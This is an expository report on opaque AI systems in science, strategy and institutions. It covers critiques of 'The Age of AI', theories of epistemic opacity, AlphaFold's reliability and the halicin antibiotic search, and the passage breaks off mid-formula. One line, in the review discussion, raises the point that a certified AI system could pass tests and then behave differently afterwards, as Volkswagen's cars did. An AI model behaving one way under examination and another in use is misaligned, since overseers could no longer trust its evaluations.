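# Opaque AI Systems and the New Concepts They May Produce: Evidence from Science, Strategy and Institutions

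## The three claims and the questions that test them

An artificial intelligence system is opaque to a person who relies on its output without knowing the steps that led to it. Most AI systems now in wide use are opaque to nearly all their users and, to a large extent, to their developers. This is because the systems follow rules that a training procedure extracted from data and stored as a very long list of numbers, rather than rules that engineers wrote. Philosophers of science were already worried about opaque computer simulations in the early 2000s. Lawyers, doctors, military planners and company managers now face a different form of the problem.

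A related idea is that some opaque systems have concepts that people lack. It gained ground as programs began to reach results that surprised experts. Such a system would be a much bigger change than the familiar machine that does sums too fast to follow, because it would sort the world by categories nobody has thought of.

Writers on the subject tend to make three claims together. The opacity claim is that people cannot follow how machine learning systems reach their results. The new-concepts claim is that some of these systems have found ways of grouping things that human experts did not have. The consequences claim is that, as a result, science, strategy and institutions such as banks, courts and armies are changing deeply. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. The opacity claim depends on what particular people know. The new-concepts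 claim requires finding a new concept in the model, or in what people can do after learning it. The consequences claim requires comparing these fields and institutions before and after the systems came into use.

### How Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher joined them

*The Age of AI* (2021) is the best-known attempt to combine the three claims into one argument. The book is by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had sketched the argument two years earlier in *The Metamorphosis*, an article for The Atlantic. There they wrote that AI systems "struggle to teach or to explain" how they arrive at solutions, and compared them to the oracle at Delphi, whose messages people had to interpret for themselves.

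The argument starts from three examples: AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself; halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with the help of a model; and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, the three authors' Wall Street Journal essay on the book's theme, concludes from these cases that AI may be "uncovering previously imperceptible but potentially vital aspects of reality". *The Age of AI* says that the model used to find halicin "detected aspects of reality humans have not detected, or perhaps cannot detect".

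The "perhaps" matters because the claim that humans *cannot* detect something is far stronger than the claim that they *have not*. The weaker claim is about the current state of a science, and one can check it against textbooks and experts. The authors consider the stronger one in a passage that the consultancy Ensemble Consulting Group reproduces. They ask whether people and machines perceive two partly overlapping realities, in which case AI would perceive things that "exist in a realm that our minds cannot conceptualise". They put this as a conditional, and it is hard to see what would confirm it. Anyone who stated one of these machine concepts would show that it was not beyond us, and a failure to state one might only mean that nobody had tried for long enough.

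*ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, the authors' second essay for The Wall Street Journal, published in February 2023, turns from new perceptions to consequences. It argues that complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", because science since the Enlightenment has advanced by steps that others could test and teach, whereas AI gives the answer without the steps. The authors expect people to trust fluent machine answers too much (automation bias) and power to concentrate among the few who control the largest models. They also fear that people will obey an authority whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The essay in The Atlantic is more specific about strategy. It argues that deterrence and arms control depend on each side knowing roughly what the other can do, and that each side would lose that knowledge if machines devised weapons and tactics in simulation.

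The links between the argument's claims are weaker than the claims themselves. At a Council on Foreign Relations lecture in December 2021, Schmidt was describing the halicin search as a triumph of teamwork between biologists and computer scientists when Kissinger interrupted, "But they didn't know why." This could mean not knowing why the drug kills bacteria, which is a question for a microbiology laboratory, or why the model picked that molecule, which is a question about the model. Not knowing either one doesn't show that the model had learned a concept. Schmidt said the search covered 100 million compounds, and it might have succeeded because it covered so many. The authors deny that speed alone explains the results, and they could be right, but their main evidence is that the results surprised people.

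The 2023 essay in The Wall Street Journal also suggests, by analogy with quantum measurement, that machine observations might "fix reality" and so speed up its evolution. This seems plainly mistaken, because a chatbot's answer does not measure anything, and physicists' detectors were recording measurements long before language models existed.

### What the reviewers objected to

Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on AI policy, reviewed the book for Issues in Science and Technology under the title *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*. His main complaint was that the authors are technological determinists who treat the spread of opaque machine learning as inevitable and then ask how people should adapt. He thought they had sidestepped the transparency debate by proposing that regulators license systems that pass tests of competence. A system can pass a test and behave differently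 afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions. He also objected to their citing Immanuel Kant on the limits of human knowledge, since Kant's motto for the Enlightenment was to dare to use one's own understanding.

Rotenberg went further and accused the book's authors of wanting people to accept being refused credit or losing a job interview without explanation. That reading looks uncharitable. *Our AI Odyssey* (2021), a largely admiring review by the political scientist Joseph Nye, quotes the book's call for certification, compliance monitoring and professional auditors, and by 2023 the three authors were urging people to interrogate AI's answers. The Volkswagen point is stronger, because it counts against any scheme that checks only how a system behaves under examination.

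Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, in The American Prospect (2021), called the book's picture of AI a false portrait and asked whom it served. They noted that most of its examples come from Google, its parent company or firms Google had bought, and that Schmidt had spent years promoting such technology to the US government. Halicin is an exception, though it comes from the university where Huttenlocher is a dean. The authors' interests make the book's cases a poor sample to generalise from, but do not make its claims false.

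Nye accepted the premise and wanted more on remedies. He observed that the algorithms guiding a swarm of drones are much harder to verify than missiles, which are large and countable, so it is unclear what arms control for AI would look like. Russell Glenn (2023), in a review for the US Army War College, thought informed readers would find little new, but that the implications for national security deserved attention.

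Oddly, these reviews say little about whether any machine had formed a new concept. *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, in The Nation, came closest to addressing the question when it complained that the book and an accompanying talk largely treated the claims of AI's promoters as fact. Rotenberg repeats, without disputing it, the story that protein-folding software uncovered molecular qualities that humans had not recognised. Whittaker and Suchman reject the superhuman language about AI without examining the cases.

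### Why access to the weights is not enough

AI systems would remain opaque even if companies opened their files, because of how neural networks are made.

A neural network consists of simple units, called artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function f:

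output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is one more adjustable number, and f is usually something very simple, such as "replace negative totals with zero". The weights start out random, so at first the network's answers are worthless. Training then repeats a short cycle. The computer feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, L. It works out, for every weight, how much L would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers L:

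new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

The fraction is the sensitivity of the error to that weight, and η is a small step size that the engineers choose. After many cycles, the errors on the training examples are small and the engineers stop training.

Nobody writes down a rule at any point. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point out that a typical model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, that the weights are adjusted automatically, and that nothing in the finished model explicitly represents a physical quantity. In an ordinary scientific model, one symbol stands for temperature and another for pressure, whereas a single weight in a network stands for nothing in particular and its contribution depends on all the others. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, even produces a different file that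 computes exactly the same thing.

Rasp and colleagues, whose climate model Buijsman and Durán discuss, trained a network to stand in for a slow physical simulation. It was very accurate within the range of its training data but failed once sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin. The network had learned a fit to the climates in its data and no physics that would carry over to a hotter one. Someone could have studied the complete list of weights for a long time without discovering this.

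For each input, a layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, which is more useful for researchers to study than single weights. A direction among these vectors can represent a concept, meaning that inputs involving the concept push the vector in that direction. Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model represents and how it reaches its outputs, and much of it consists of looking for such directions.

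### Opaque to whom

The standard definition of opacity predates the present wave of AI. It comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Two colleagues had held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems, and Humphreys replied that simulations push humans away from the centre of the pursuit of knowledge. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". A step is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it matters to whether one may trust the result.

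So the definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, and calling a system opaque is incomplete without saying to whom and when. A step in a proof may be so trivial to one mathematician that she skips it, while to another it is part of what justifies the theorem. Humphreys adds a stronger notion for cases where study will not help. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because they involve too many computations, done too fast, for any person or group to go through.

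Essential opacity is a property of a process, so people may still be able to reach, check and understand the result by other means. Suppose mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can solve today. Humphreys says the opacity between the model and its application would then disappear. People still couldn't survey the original computation, but they could get the same result from the exact solutions.

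The definition leaves out what keeps X from knowing. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. If a taxi company keeps its pricing formula private, a passenger cannot find out why the app doubled the fare, though an engineer at the company could explain it. The second is lack of technical training. People who cannot read code would learn nothing from the complete source code of their tax software. The third is a mismatch between the scale at which machine learning works and the scale at which people reason. An engineer can print out the weight that a spam filter gives to each of many thousands of words and still not have the kind of reason a person would give for why one email went to the junk folder.

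Disclosure or an outside audit addresses secrecy, and education addresses lack of training, but neither helps much with scale. Scale is the only one of the three that could make a system essentially opaque to people in general. A commercial language model is typically opaque to its users for all three reasons, and to its developers mostly because of its scale.

Burrell's distinction also shows that the argument about deterrence in The Atlantic shifts between two kinds of opacity. In that argument, arms control is upset because each side hides its AI-developed weapons from the other. Armies practised this kind of secrecy long before machine learning. The point about treaties does not depend on whether generals can follow the reasoning of *their own* systems.

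### Results, methods, concepts and understanding

In this report, a concept is a way of grouping cases that one can apply to new cases and use in reasoning. A machine concept is a pattern inside a model that the model uses in this way, whether or not people have a word for it. It may match a human word only loosely. Buijsman and Durán mention image classifiers that label a panda as a gibbon after someone alters a few chosen pixels, so whatever such a network uses for "panda" differs somewhat from the human concept.

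A concept is novel if it is absent from the human practice it is compared with, so novelty is relative. A pattern may be new to chess manuals but familiar to a few grandmasters who never wrote it down. Anyone who calls a concept new should therefore say which body of knowledge they searched.

The history of scurvy shows how a concept differs from a result and from a method. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave pairs of sick sailors different remedies and saw that the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered. The recovery was a new result, and comparing treatments side by side was close to a new method. The concept came in the early twentieth century, when researchers began to speak of vitamins and of diseases caused by the lack of one. It applied at once to beriberi and other illnesses unconnected with seafaring. Much writing on AI treats a striking result as if it were already a concept,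 but we would expect striking results whether or not AI had produced new concepts.

Scurvy also shows what understanding adds. Understanding a result means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it and use it on new problems. The Royal Navy knew that citrus juice worked, but not why. In the nineteenth century it switched from lemons to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C, and scurvy came back on polar expeditions. Knowing that the juice worked had been enough until the circumstances changed, and roughly the same thing happened with the climate network.

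The slogan about knowledge without understanding conflates two things to understand about AI. According to Buijsman and Durán, Srećković and colleagues distinguish explanations of the process (how the model reached its prediction) from explanations of the phenomenon (why the world is that way). They are pessimistic about both. A model picks up correlations, they argue, and if nobody can extract those correlations, nobody can design an experiment to test whether any of them is causal. But this argument only covers what people can learn from the model alone. A scientist might still take a prediction, ignore how the model made it, and work out the explanation independently.

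Philosophers have long distinguished discovery, which is how someone arrived at an idea, from justification, which is the evidence or proof that the idea is right. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras, mailed pages of formulas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, nearly all without proof. He credited a goddess with his inspiration. Hardy and others proved many of the formulas and found that some of his claims about prime numbers were false. How Ramanujan arrived at the formulas was opaque to everyone, possibly even to him, but that did not matter once there were proofs.

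Opacity is harmful when nobody can check an output independently and its credibility depends on the process that produced it. A laboratory can test a drug, but nobody can rerun a war to see whether the advice was good. Even in such cases, researchers disagree about how much one needs to know about the process. According to Buijsman and Durán, Durán and Formanek hold that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable model produced it, with reliability based on validation tests, robustness checks, track record and expert knowledge. Symons and Alvarado require more, including a grounding in established theory, which would be hard to provide for most machine learning models.

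### Why the consequences do not follow

An opaque system does not have to contain anything new. The spam filter is opaque because of its scale, but it sorts mail into two categories that everybody already had. A new concept also does not have to change anything, even when a person states it clearly. Gregor Mendel published his idea of discrete hereditary factors in 1866, and biologists made almost nothing of it until 1900. The Admiralty similarly waited until 1795 to act on Lind's result by ordering a general issue of lemon juice.

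An AI system can also have large consequences without producing a new concept. If a bank defers to a model that ranks applicants on conventional grounds, people still lose loans for reasons that nobody will tell them. Automation bias, on which much of the 2023 argument in The Wall Street Journal relies, requires only output that sounds confident. Consequences depend heavily on whether people can check an output, who has an incentive to act on it and what an institution's rules allow, and nobody can learn these things by examining the inside of the model.

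So the claims have to be tested case by case, and four questions keep them apart.

1. To whom was the system opaque, and why? An answer names the person: the user, who relies on the output, the developer, or someone whom the output affects. It also says whether secrecy, lack of training or scale stood in the way.
2. Did the system yield a new concept, or only a new result? The comparison needs a stated body of human knowledge, and the grouping has to work on cases other than the one that made the headlines.
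3. Could people state the concept and use it? Someone who has really acquired it should be able to sort fresh cases, or solve fresh problems, with the machine switched off.
4. What measurably changed? Here a forecast of transformation does not count, however distinguished the forecaster. What counts is a difference in what people do or how well they do it, preferably against a comparison group that never had the system.

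## Protein structures: relying on a predictor that no one can follow

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from the gene, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Crystallographers have to get the protein to form crystals, fire X-rays at them and build a model that fits the pattern of scattered rays. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues showed that an enzyme they had unravelled would fold back into its working shape on its own in a test tube. The sequence therefore had to contain enough information to determine the shape, and biologists spent the next fifty years trying to compute the shape from the sequence.

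"Protein folding" refers to both the problem of predicting a protein's final shape and the problem of explaining how the chain reaches it so quickly, when there are far too many possible shapes to try at random. AlphaFold, a series of models from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins but made little progress on the second problem. Biologists rely on AlphaFold every day even though nobody can follow how it reaches its answers, so it is a good case for asking when an opaque method deserves trust.

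### How AlphaFold gets from a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2 (2020) starts by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms. It lines these up so that each column shows how one position in the protein chain has varied during evolution. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other, so columns that vary together suggest contact. Biologists had used this clue for years. DeepMind added a network that passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of positions. The last part of the network converts the result into coordinates for the atoms, and the program feeds its output back through the network a few times to refine it.

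Each amino acid in the chain (each residue) also gets a confidence score between 0 and 100, which DeepMind calls pLDDT. It estimates how well that residue would do if someone compared the prediction with the true structure. To make the comparison, one takes the residue's central carbon atom and finds the central carbons of all other residues within 15 ångströms in the true structure. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) One then works out what fraction of these distances the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four fractions p:

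score = 100 × (p₀.₅ + p₁ + p₂ + p₄) / 4

Suppose a residue has 20 such neighbours, and the prediction gets 10, 14, 18 and 20 of the distances right at the four tolerances. The fractions are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.775, so the residue scores 77.5. A new protein has no known structure to compare with, so a part of the network trained on proteins with known structures estimates the score from the network's internal numbers. DeepMind calls scores above 90 very high confidence and scores below 50 very low.

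The score only concerns distances to fairly close neighbours, so it can be high throughout both halves of a protein even if the predicted angle between them is wrong. AlphaFold supplies a separate table of expected errors for checking how the halves are positioned relative to each other, but a newcomer may never open it.

### A strong record with known gaps

The field's main test is CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and the contestants predict them from the sequences. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the contest's main measure, where about 90 counts as comparable to experiment. Its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best entry.

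Progress since that result has mostly been in scale. In 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly all human proteins. They gave confident positions (a score above 70) for 58% of the residues, compared with the 17% covered by decades of experiments. A year later its public database held more than 200 million structures. AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. Other teams have since built similar open models, such as Boltz-2 (2025), which also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a new system that it claimed more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard set of unfamiliar protein–drug pairs.

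The reasons for the opacity have changed over time. Anyone can download AlphaFold 2's code and weights, but its scale makes it opaque to both its developers and its users. DeepMind first published AlphaFold 3 without the code, which it released to academics only after protests. Isomorphic Labs has kept its system private, so it is opaque to biologists elsewhere because of secrecy as well as scale.

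The gaps in the record are fairly well known:

- Long stretches of many proteins have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as loose loops with low scores, which is informative in itself. AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents tidy structure there, as its developers acknowledged.
- Changing a single amino acid can stop a protein from folding. AlphaFold 2 tends to return almost the same shape for the mutant as for the original.
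- Some proteins switch between two folds, and the model typically finds only one of them.
- Complexes unlike those in the training data are unreliable. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, writing in Nature Communications in 2025, took an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, and replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models went on putting ATP in the same pocket.

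Even confident predictions for ordinary proteins can be wrong. In a 2023 Nature Methods paper, Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions directly with X-ray data. Many matched closely, but some with very high confidence scores had distorted or misplaced parts, and the researchers recommended treating every prediction as a hypothesis.

### Control over what?

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, turns Humphreys's worry about people losing their central place in science into something one can check. On this account, scientists have epistemic control over a method to the degree that it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that what the method does is responsive to standards the field accepts. Tracing means that somebody can explain, in the field's terms, how the method arrived at its result. A biologist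 who copies DNA with the polymerase chain reaction has both, because she can check each step against current benchmarks and explain how the final sample was produced.

Tracing mostly fails with AlphaFold. Nobody can explain in biochemical terms why the network put a loop in one place and not 3 Å to the left. Tracking works much better, because biologists judge a predicted structure by the same standards as any other, such as bond lengths, clashes between atoms and fit to experimental data.

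Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the loss because how much control scientists need depends on what they are trying to do. In Ratti's example, from cancer genomics, a large model that sorts tumours into molecular types cannot be turned into an account of the mechanism, because that requires matching the model's parts to genes, proteins and processes. But biologists can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measures, so its opacity does little harm to the sorting itself. The same seems true of AlphaFold, where scientists have control over the predicted shapes but almost none over explanations of folding.

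How a network was trained can also be opaque, as well as how it predicts. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity and trace it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems. Small differences in the random starting weights can grow into large ones. Each update depends on the results of earlier updates. Training is also sensitive to which data the network gets. Networks learn through these features, so removing them would change the method, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

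Researchers understand some of how AlphaFold learns. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch as an open system called OpenFold, described in Nature Methods in 2024. They matched the original's accuracy and examined the structures that the half-trained network produced, which showed that it learned different scales of structure in stages. This finding falls far short of an account of each weight, and a biologist who wants to know whether a particular structure is right gains little from learning how the weights got their values.

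### Trust without inspection

Durán and Formanek accept that humans cannot check every step of most scientific computing, and they do not rely on inspection as a source of trust. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is likely to be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works. That would not follow if a bad machine had made today's good cup by luck.

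Durán and Formanek apply the same reasoning to simulations. They argue that a reliable model justifies belief in its results, a view they call computational reliabilism, which Durán has since extended to algorithms more broadly. Goldman's original theory did not require the believer to know that the process was reliable, but Durán and Formanek want scientists to be able to give reasons for thinking it is, and then reasons for trusting the tests they cite. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

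AlphaFold is close to an ideal case for this view. Its developers did not choose the CASP proteins and could not have seen the answers, and experimenters have kept checking its predictions since. But a model can only be called reliable for a particular range of cases. A median score of 92.4 on the proteins of one contest does not support a prediction about a mutant or an unfamiliar drug, even though the same weights produce both. Buijsman and Durán concede that the theory does not specify how to find this range, but finding it is most of the problem for a working biologist.

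The range also depends on who is reading the output. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) points out that the whole process leading to a person's belief has to be reliable, including the person's own reasoning. It describes a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A beginner concludes that there is certainly a door, while somebody who knows the system's limits is more careful, so the process is reliable only for the second reader. A student can make the beginner's mistake with AlphaFold's confidence score. Seeing 95 on every residue, the student may take the angle between two halves of a protein as established, although the score doesn't measure confidence in that angle. The paper adds that the reliability required depends on the moral stakes. That seems right, since an error rate that only delays a laboratory by a week could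 be unacceptable in choosing a treatment.

### Neither a thermometer nor a colleague

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning and asks what justifies them. A good score on test data is not enough, because training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so common that no test set will contain all the important ones. Opacity makes this worse, because nobody can inspect the models to see which has learned something that will carry over to new cases.

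People trust many instruments they do not understand. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, but light from Jupiter passed through the glass and would behave the same way the next night. Duede calls such instruments physically mediated. No physical process connects a protein to AlphaFold's output. A computer simulation also lacks such a link, but scientists know which equations it solves and why the numerical method should work. For a deep network, they know the arithmetic but not what principles, if any, it implements.

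Relying on the model also differs from relying on an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody can check the proof. A crystallographer who places a loop in an unusual position can show the X-ray data that led her to do it, whereas AlphaFold provides only a score. Even if the network has reasons, others cannot examine them, and the available tools only estimate how the output would change if the input did. Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning is a new kind of trust that philosophers have yet to describe properly.

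This is convincing about instruments and experts. The argument against relying on a track record is weaker for AlphaFold than for most models, because there is evidence about why the record might extend to new cases, and we can have that evidence without examining the network. Buijsman and Durán quote Skolnick and colleagues, who attribute AlphaFold 2's success to the library of known structures for single protein domains (compact units of a chain), which they say "is essentially complete". If nature uses a limited stock of shapes and experimenters have seen nearly all of them, a new protein will rarely differ much from known ones.

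OpenFold learned more than a catalogue of known structures, however. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained it on data from which they had removed almost all examples of certain structural elements, and it still generalised remarkably well. How much it learned beyond that catalogue is uncertain, and the ATP experiment shows that a predictor can fail to capture the chemistry of binding. Both findings came from deliberately changing the training data or the input and observing the result. Duede expects experiments on models to supply the missing justification.

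It is also unclear who answers for the result. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that existing accounts, including Durán and Formanek's, do not settle this, because opaque AI fits poorly with the usual picture of science as a network of people who trust one another. The problem is tolerable for AlphaFold 2, because many laboratories can test it, but greater for a model that one company keeps private.

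### What black hole images suggest

Of these philosophers, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) give the most practical answer, in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio dishes that photographs the surroundings of black holes. Its data are so sparse and noisy that many different images fit them, and the data arrive faster than astronomers can analyse them, which makes machine learning tempting.

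They propose that scientists may rely on an opaque method in a domain they have already explored by other means if the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, somebody tracks the biases that design choices introduce, and the method has passed tests in that domain. Outside such a domain, they also ask for agreement with results from independent methods. Otherwise a model can look excellent and fail as soon as the data change. They cite a network that, given a single simulated galaxy, could estimate the density of matter in the universe to within about 10%. It worked on galaxies from the set of simulations it was trained on but failed on galaxies from another set.

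One of Doboszewski and Elder's cases is PRIMO, a program that learned from simulations of hot gas around black holes and produced a much sharper version of the famous image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The detail finer than the telescopes could resolve comes from the simulations, and Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on it because no independent method can confirm it. They are worried about the simulations rather than PRIMO's own algorithm, which is not especially opaque. Physicists cannot fully explain why the simulations fail for the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy.

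These conditions are a better guide to when AlphaFold can be trusted than any overall verdict on the model. The training data are broad and the blind tests cover the task when users want the shape of a natural, single-chain protein with many known relatives, though they still need to account for the overrepresentation of proteins that crystallise easily. Predictions of how a drug binds to an unfamiliar protein, or of what a mutation does, fall outside the tested domain and need a second line of evidence, usually an experiment. A biologist may therefore be right to trust AlphaFold for one question about a protein but not for another, and she does not have to follow the network's steps in either case.

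### A new concept, or 200 million structures?

Trusting a structure is different from understanding it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whose argument Buijsman and Durán discuss, thinks that opacity is often not what prevents understanding. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move if more than 70% of their neighbours belong to another group, producing segregated districts. How much the model helps us understand real segregation depends on whether real people move for that reason, not on whether Schelling runs it on a chequerboard or a computer. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence on this point "link uncertainty", and holds that scientists can learn from an opaque model if the link between the model and the world is well supported.

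Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Schelling's model explains something only because people put the rule in it and so know what it is. Nobody put a rule for folding into AlphaFold. The case seems to favour their objection, because the evidence linking AlphaFold's predicted shapes to real ones is about as strong as such evidence gets, yet it has not produced an explanation of why chains fold as they do. Sullivan could reply, correctly, that the evidence linking AlphaFold to the *process* of folding is weak. Buijsman and Durán quote Perrakis and Sixma, who note that AlphaFold accurately predicts the shape of a haemoglobin chain on its own, although the chain would never take that shape in nature without haem, the iron-bearing molecule it holds.

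Having an explanation is only one kind of understanding. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) distinguishes explanatory understanding from objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, and from pragmatic understanding, which consists of skills that people have worked to acquire. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray has pragmatic understanding even if she cannot explain her method. Stuart denies that current algorithms have pragmatic understanding, but thinks people can gain it by using them. A plausible example is biologists who have learned to tell whether a low score from AlphaFold means that a region has no fixed shape or only that the database held too few related sequences. AlphaFold has probably added to objectual understanding too, by showing which proteins resemble each other.

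There is little evidence for the story, repeated in Rotenberg's review of *The Age of AI*, that protein-folding software uncovered molecular qualities that humans had not recognised. The most interesting possible example comes from Roney and Ovchinnikov, in Physical Review Letters in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures without any related sequences, and found that its confidence scores ranked the good structures above the bad ones about as well as the best existing methods. They took this as evidence that the network had learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable a given shape is. Perrakis and Sixma, however, hold that AlphaFold has not learned the energy minima that matter for folding in real life. Both could be partly right, because ranking finished shapes does not require a correct account of what happens in a cell. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right,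 the network contains a machine concept, but not a novel one, because chemists have reasoned about energy since the nineteenth century.

The predictions led to new concepts on a modest scale. When researchers used other software to sort the database by shape, they found arrangements that matched nothing in the experimental record, including one they named the β-flower. It fits the definition of a novel concept used so far, because people can state it and recognise it in the next protein. But people formed it by applying ordinary clustering to structures that AlphaFold had predicted, and such structures have so far been AlphaFold's main contribution to biology.

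### Science as a whole

One protein model is not enough to conclude that AI is changing science in general, and several groups have tried to measure this across whole fields. The largest such study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in Nature in January 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers applied AI. Measured against expert labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of true cases it found.

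Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure the range of topics, they placed papers in a space where similar texts lie close together and compared how much of it AI papers and other papers covered. AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how much papers that build on the same work cite one another. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards problems that already have plenty of data. AlphaFold fits that pattern, since it depended on structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over half a century.

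In a second study, *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications. They labelled techniques by purpose, so that linear regression counts as inference (finding out how something works) and deep networks as prediction. Prediction has been displacing inference even in the health and social sciences, where researchers traditionally wanted interpretable models. Deep learning drove the change from 2015 to 2021, and since 2022 researchers have increasingly relied on commercial models whose data they cannot see. This is roughly what Ratti would expect. A field that adopts opaque tools comes under pressure to prefer the goals those tools serve well, so molecular biologists who set out to find mechanisms may end up classifying. The count's obvious weakness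 is that a researcher may use regression without thinking it worth mentioning in the abstract.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett had warned of something like this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Nature, 2024). They feared that scientists would produce more and understand less. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also regard the tool as free of any standpoint when it reflects its data and its makers. A structural biologist who neglected shapeless proteins because AlphaFold has little to offer on them would be making the second mistake.

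The narrowing that Hao and colleagues report is consistent with this warning but does not confirm it. An illusion is a false belief about one's own understanding, and counting papers does not show what researchers believe. The career figures are also hard to interpret. Ambitious scientists in large, well-funded groups may take up AI sooner and would have published more anyway, so one can't conclude that AI tripled anyone's output. It is also unclear whether AI narrowed the range of topics, because fields that were already crowded and rich in data may have adopted it first. And 4.63% is a small difference on a scale that depends on how a language model measures the similarity between papers.

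Neither study separates opaque models that researchers tested carefully from those they used on faith, the distinction that mattered for AlphaFold. Researchers could make a sharper comparison using AlphaFold's staggered release. Its predictions for humans and 20 other species became public in July 2021, and those for most other organisms about a year later. One could compare what biologists chose to study in the two groups of species during the year when only the first had predicted structures.

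## Halicin: an antibiotic found by an opaque model

Most classes of antibiotics come from soil microbes, and researchers who search soil today keep finding the same molecules. Since the 1980s drug companies have also tested large collections of synthetic chemicals. Stokes, Yang and colleagues reported in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020) that this method had not produced any new antibiotics for patients. They trained a neural network to select molecules for testing, including halicin, which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher made famous.

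A suspected antibiotic is much easier to check than a predicted protein structure, because researchers can test whether bacteria grow in its presence. There is therefore little dispute here about trusting opaque methods, but the model's contribution needs explaining.

### From 2,335 molecules to one

The team first grew *E. coli* bacteria in small wells, added a different molecule to each, and measured the growth after 16 hours. They tested 1,760 molecules from a library of approved drugs, plus 800 natural products. Removing duplicates left 2,335 molecules, and the 120 that had cut growth by at least 80% counted as hits. The team then trained the network on the structures of all 2,335, each labelled as a hit or a non-hit. The labels contained no information about how any molecule worked.

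Older programs described a molecule with a checklist that chemists had drawn up, such as which chemical groups it contains. A message-passing network learns its own description. It treats the molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and starts with a list of simple facts about each atom and bond, such as the element and whether the bond is single or double. It then repeatedly updates each bond's list, h, using the lists of the bonds next to it:

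new h = f(W × (h ⊕ Σh′))

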